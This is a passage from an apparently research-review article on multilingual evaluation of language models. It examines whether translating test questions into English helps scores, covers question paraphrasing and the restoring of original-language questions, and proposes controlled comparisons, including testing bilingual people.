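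The researchers' last experiment changed only the wording of the questions. A DeepSeek model, instructed to preserve the meaning and the answer, rewrote 119 of the translated questions in more natural Chinese. Across five models, accuracy rose by 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.1. It rose by 10.3 points on "high-residue" questions and fell by 1.5 on "low-residue" ones. The researchers see this difference as a sign that translated wording hurts accuracy.

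The way they chose these groups makes that conclusion doubtful. They labelled a question high-residue if all three OpenAI models got it right in English but at least one failed it in Chinese, and low-residue if all three got it right in both languages. Scores on the first group were therefore likely to rise on a second attempt, while scores on the second could hardly change except to fall. Asking the Chinese questions again without rewriting them would show how much of the pattern comes from this selection.

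Two people checked 50 of the rewritten questions, and both approved 46. On those 46, the overall gain was only 0.9 points. In an earlier version of the experiment, rewriting seemed to affect the two families of models differently, partly because a formatting mistake printed each option's letter twice.

### Putting the original question back

If a model does better with both the original question and an English translation than with the translation alone, the original must have supplied something useful. *Multilingual Reasoning Cascades Need More Context* (Mazumder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini. In the standard version, the model translates the question into English, solves it, and translates the answer back if necessary. In the other version, the model also sees the original question, its English translation and the English reasoning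 in a final step, and can revise the answer.

The extra material significantly improved the result in 18 of 30 combinations of model and test, and made no significant difference in 10. But the final step also gives the model a second chance at the question, and for most tests the prompt includes an instruction to consider the culture. The English questions are a partial control, because translating them into English loses no cultural content. On GlobalMMLU, Llama's English score rose from 52 to 57 per cent and Mistral's from 32 to 40. Both gained more in English than on average across all 42 languages. So at least part of the benefit must come from something other than recovering cultural content, though a weak model can garble an English question when prompted to translate it.

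A better comparison gives the final step the English answer and only one version of the question. The table shows the results on four tests with free-text answers, scored out of 100 by how many short character sequences an answer shares with the reference.

| Test | Llama, English question | Llama, original question | Mistral, English question | Mistral, original question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya | 11.1 | 13.5 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
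| BLEnD | 10.6 | 11.9 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Global-PIQA (without options) | 12.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| MKQA | 15.3 | 16.5 | 12.0 | 13.2 |

Results were better every time the model had the original question, with the same number of steps. However, the answers had to be in the language of the question, so the original may have helped with the wording of the answer. In one example, the question, written in Malay, was what people usually eat first when they break their fast. The model understood it both times. Without the original question, it correctly answered "Dates" in English but translated this as *tarikh*, a calendar date. With the original available, it wrote *kurma*, the fruit.

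Tests answered with only a letter or a number avoid this problem, and on them the original had no consistent advantage. On MGSM, Llama scored 38.7 per cent with the original and 33.7 with the English, while Mistral scored 27.0 and 29.5. On mCSQA, Llama did much worse with the original (50.4 per cent) than with the English (64.3).

Even if including the original text clearly improved scores, that would not show that the content missing from the translation was cultural. With the full set of extra material, Llama's MGSM score rose from 40.2 to 49.5 per cent, close to the 51.8 it reached in direct inference. On these arithmetic problems, Llama was probably correcting errors in its own translations. GPT-5.4-mini rated only 40 per cent of Llama's translations as faithful, compared with 27 per cent of Mistral's and 65 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. Mistranslated local terms affected about 2 per cent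 of translations or less. Bad formatting, changes to the events described and invented material were far more common.

Seeing the original question can also help even when the translation is accurate. For example, the English translation of a Portuguese question about the main ingredient of *chanfana* keeps the name of the dish. Reasoning in English, the model placed the dish in Spain and answered lamb. When it could see the Portuguese question, it correctly answered goat. The model probably inferred the dish's country from the language of the question.

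Translation may have lost information even if adding the original question back doesn't improve the score. On BLEnD, which asks about everyday life in different cultures, GPT-4o-mini scored 22.1 with direct inference and 17.3 after translation. Adding the original question and the other material left the score at 17.3. The model may have relied too heavily on the English answer it had already produced.

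A cleaner experiment would use accurate translations and multiple-choice questions, and have the model answer each question twice, once with only the English translation and once with both the translation and the original. The experiments that inserted English text into reasoning traces always kept the original question, so they lack the English-only condition.

### What each explanation predicts

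The table sets out what we should expect from five comparisons if each explanation were the main one.

| Comparison | The model fails to process the language | Translation changes cultural content | The tests came from English | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation alone or with the original | Little difference if the translation is good | The original helps, mainly on local questions | Little difference, or the original brings back its faults | In part |
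| Self-translation or a paraphrase in the same language | Self-translation does better | The paraphrase does better on local questions | A natural paraphrase recovers some of the gain on translated tests | Not directly |
| Human or machine translation of native questions | Both help, and the more accurate one helps more | Human translation loses less but may add clues | Neither helps | Yes, on local facts |
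| Corrected or uncorrected test questions | The gain from translation remains | The gain changes little unless the answer key was at fault | The gain shrinks or disappears | In part |
| Bilingual people answering both versions | People do equally well on both | People do worse in English, or better if the translator added clues | People do worse on the translated version than on the English original | Apparently not |

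The paraphrase comparison would also address the objection about extra computation. The Chinese rewriting experiment is similar, but a different model usually wrote the paraphrases, and Lin and colleagues did not compare them with self-translations of the same questions.

Models score higher on *MultiLoKo* with human translation than with machine translation. This could be because machine translation loses content or because it makes more mistakes. *Be My Cheese?* (2026) suggests that human and machine translations are likely to differ on idioms and puns. Native speakers of 15 languages rated translations by seven language models and found that the models often translated idioms and puns badly even when the grammar was good. A human translation of *CulturALL* could show how much of its eight-point loss was avoidable.

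*The Masked Advantage* (2026) had native speakers rate the machine translations of its culture-specific questions and kept only those with the top rating. This makes poor translation an unlikely cause of any remaining difference. But the filter may also remove questions that no translator could put into English, and translation should do the most harm on those questions.

Researchers still need to run translate-test on both the original and corrected versions of the MGSM questions that were corrected, preferably with a model that has more room to improve than GPT-5.

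Testing bilingual people could show whether a question and its translation are equally hard for readers who understand both languages. Each person should answer a given question in only one language, so that they don't remember it from the other version. Suppose bilingual speakers score 90 per cent on native Swahili questions and 89 on the English versions, while a model's score rises from 50 to 70. The translation did not make the questions easier for people, so the model's gain probably reflects its weakness in Swahili or better recall in English. If people's scores fell to 60 per cent in English, the translation would have lost something they needed. A rise to 98 would suggest that the translator had added clues.

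Bilingual speakers may still do well on a poor translation because they know the place the original text comes from and can guess what is missing. Researchers could reduce this problem by also testing people who know the culture but haven't been told which country the questions are about.
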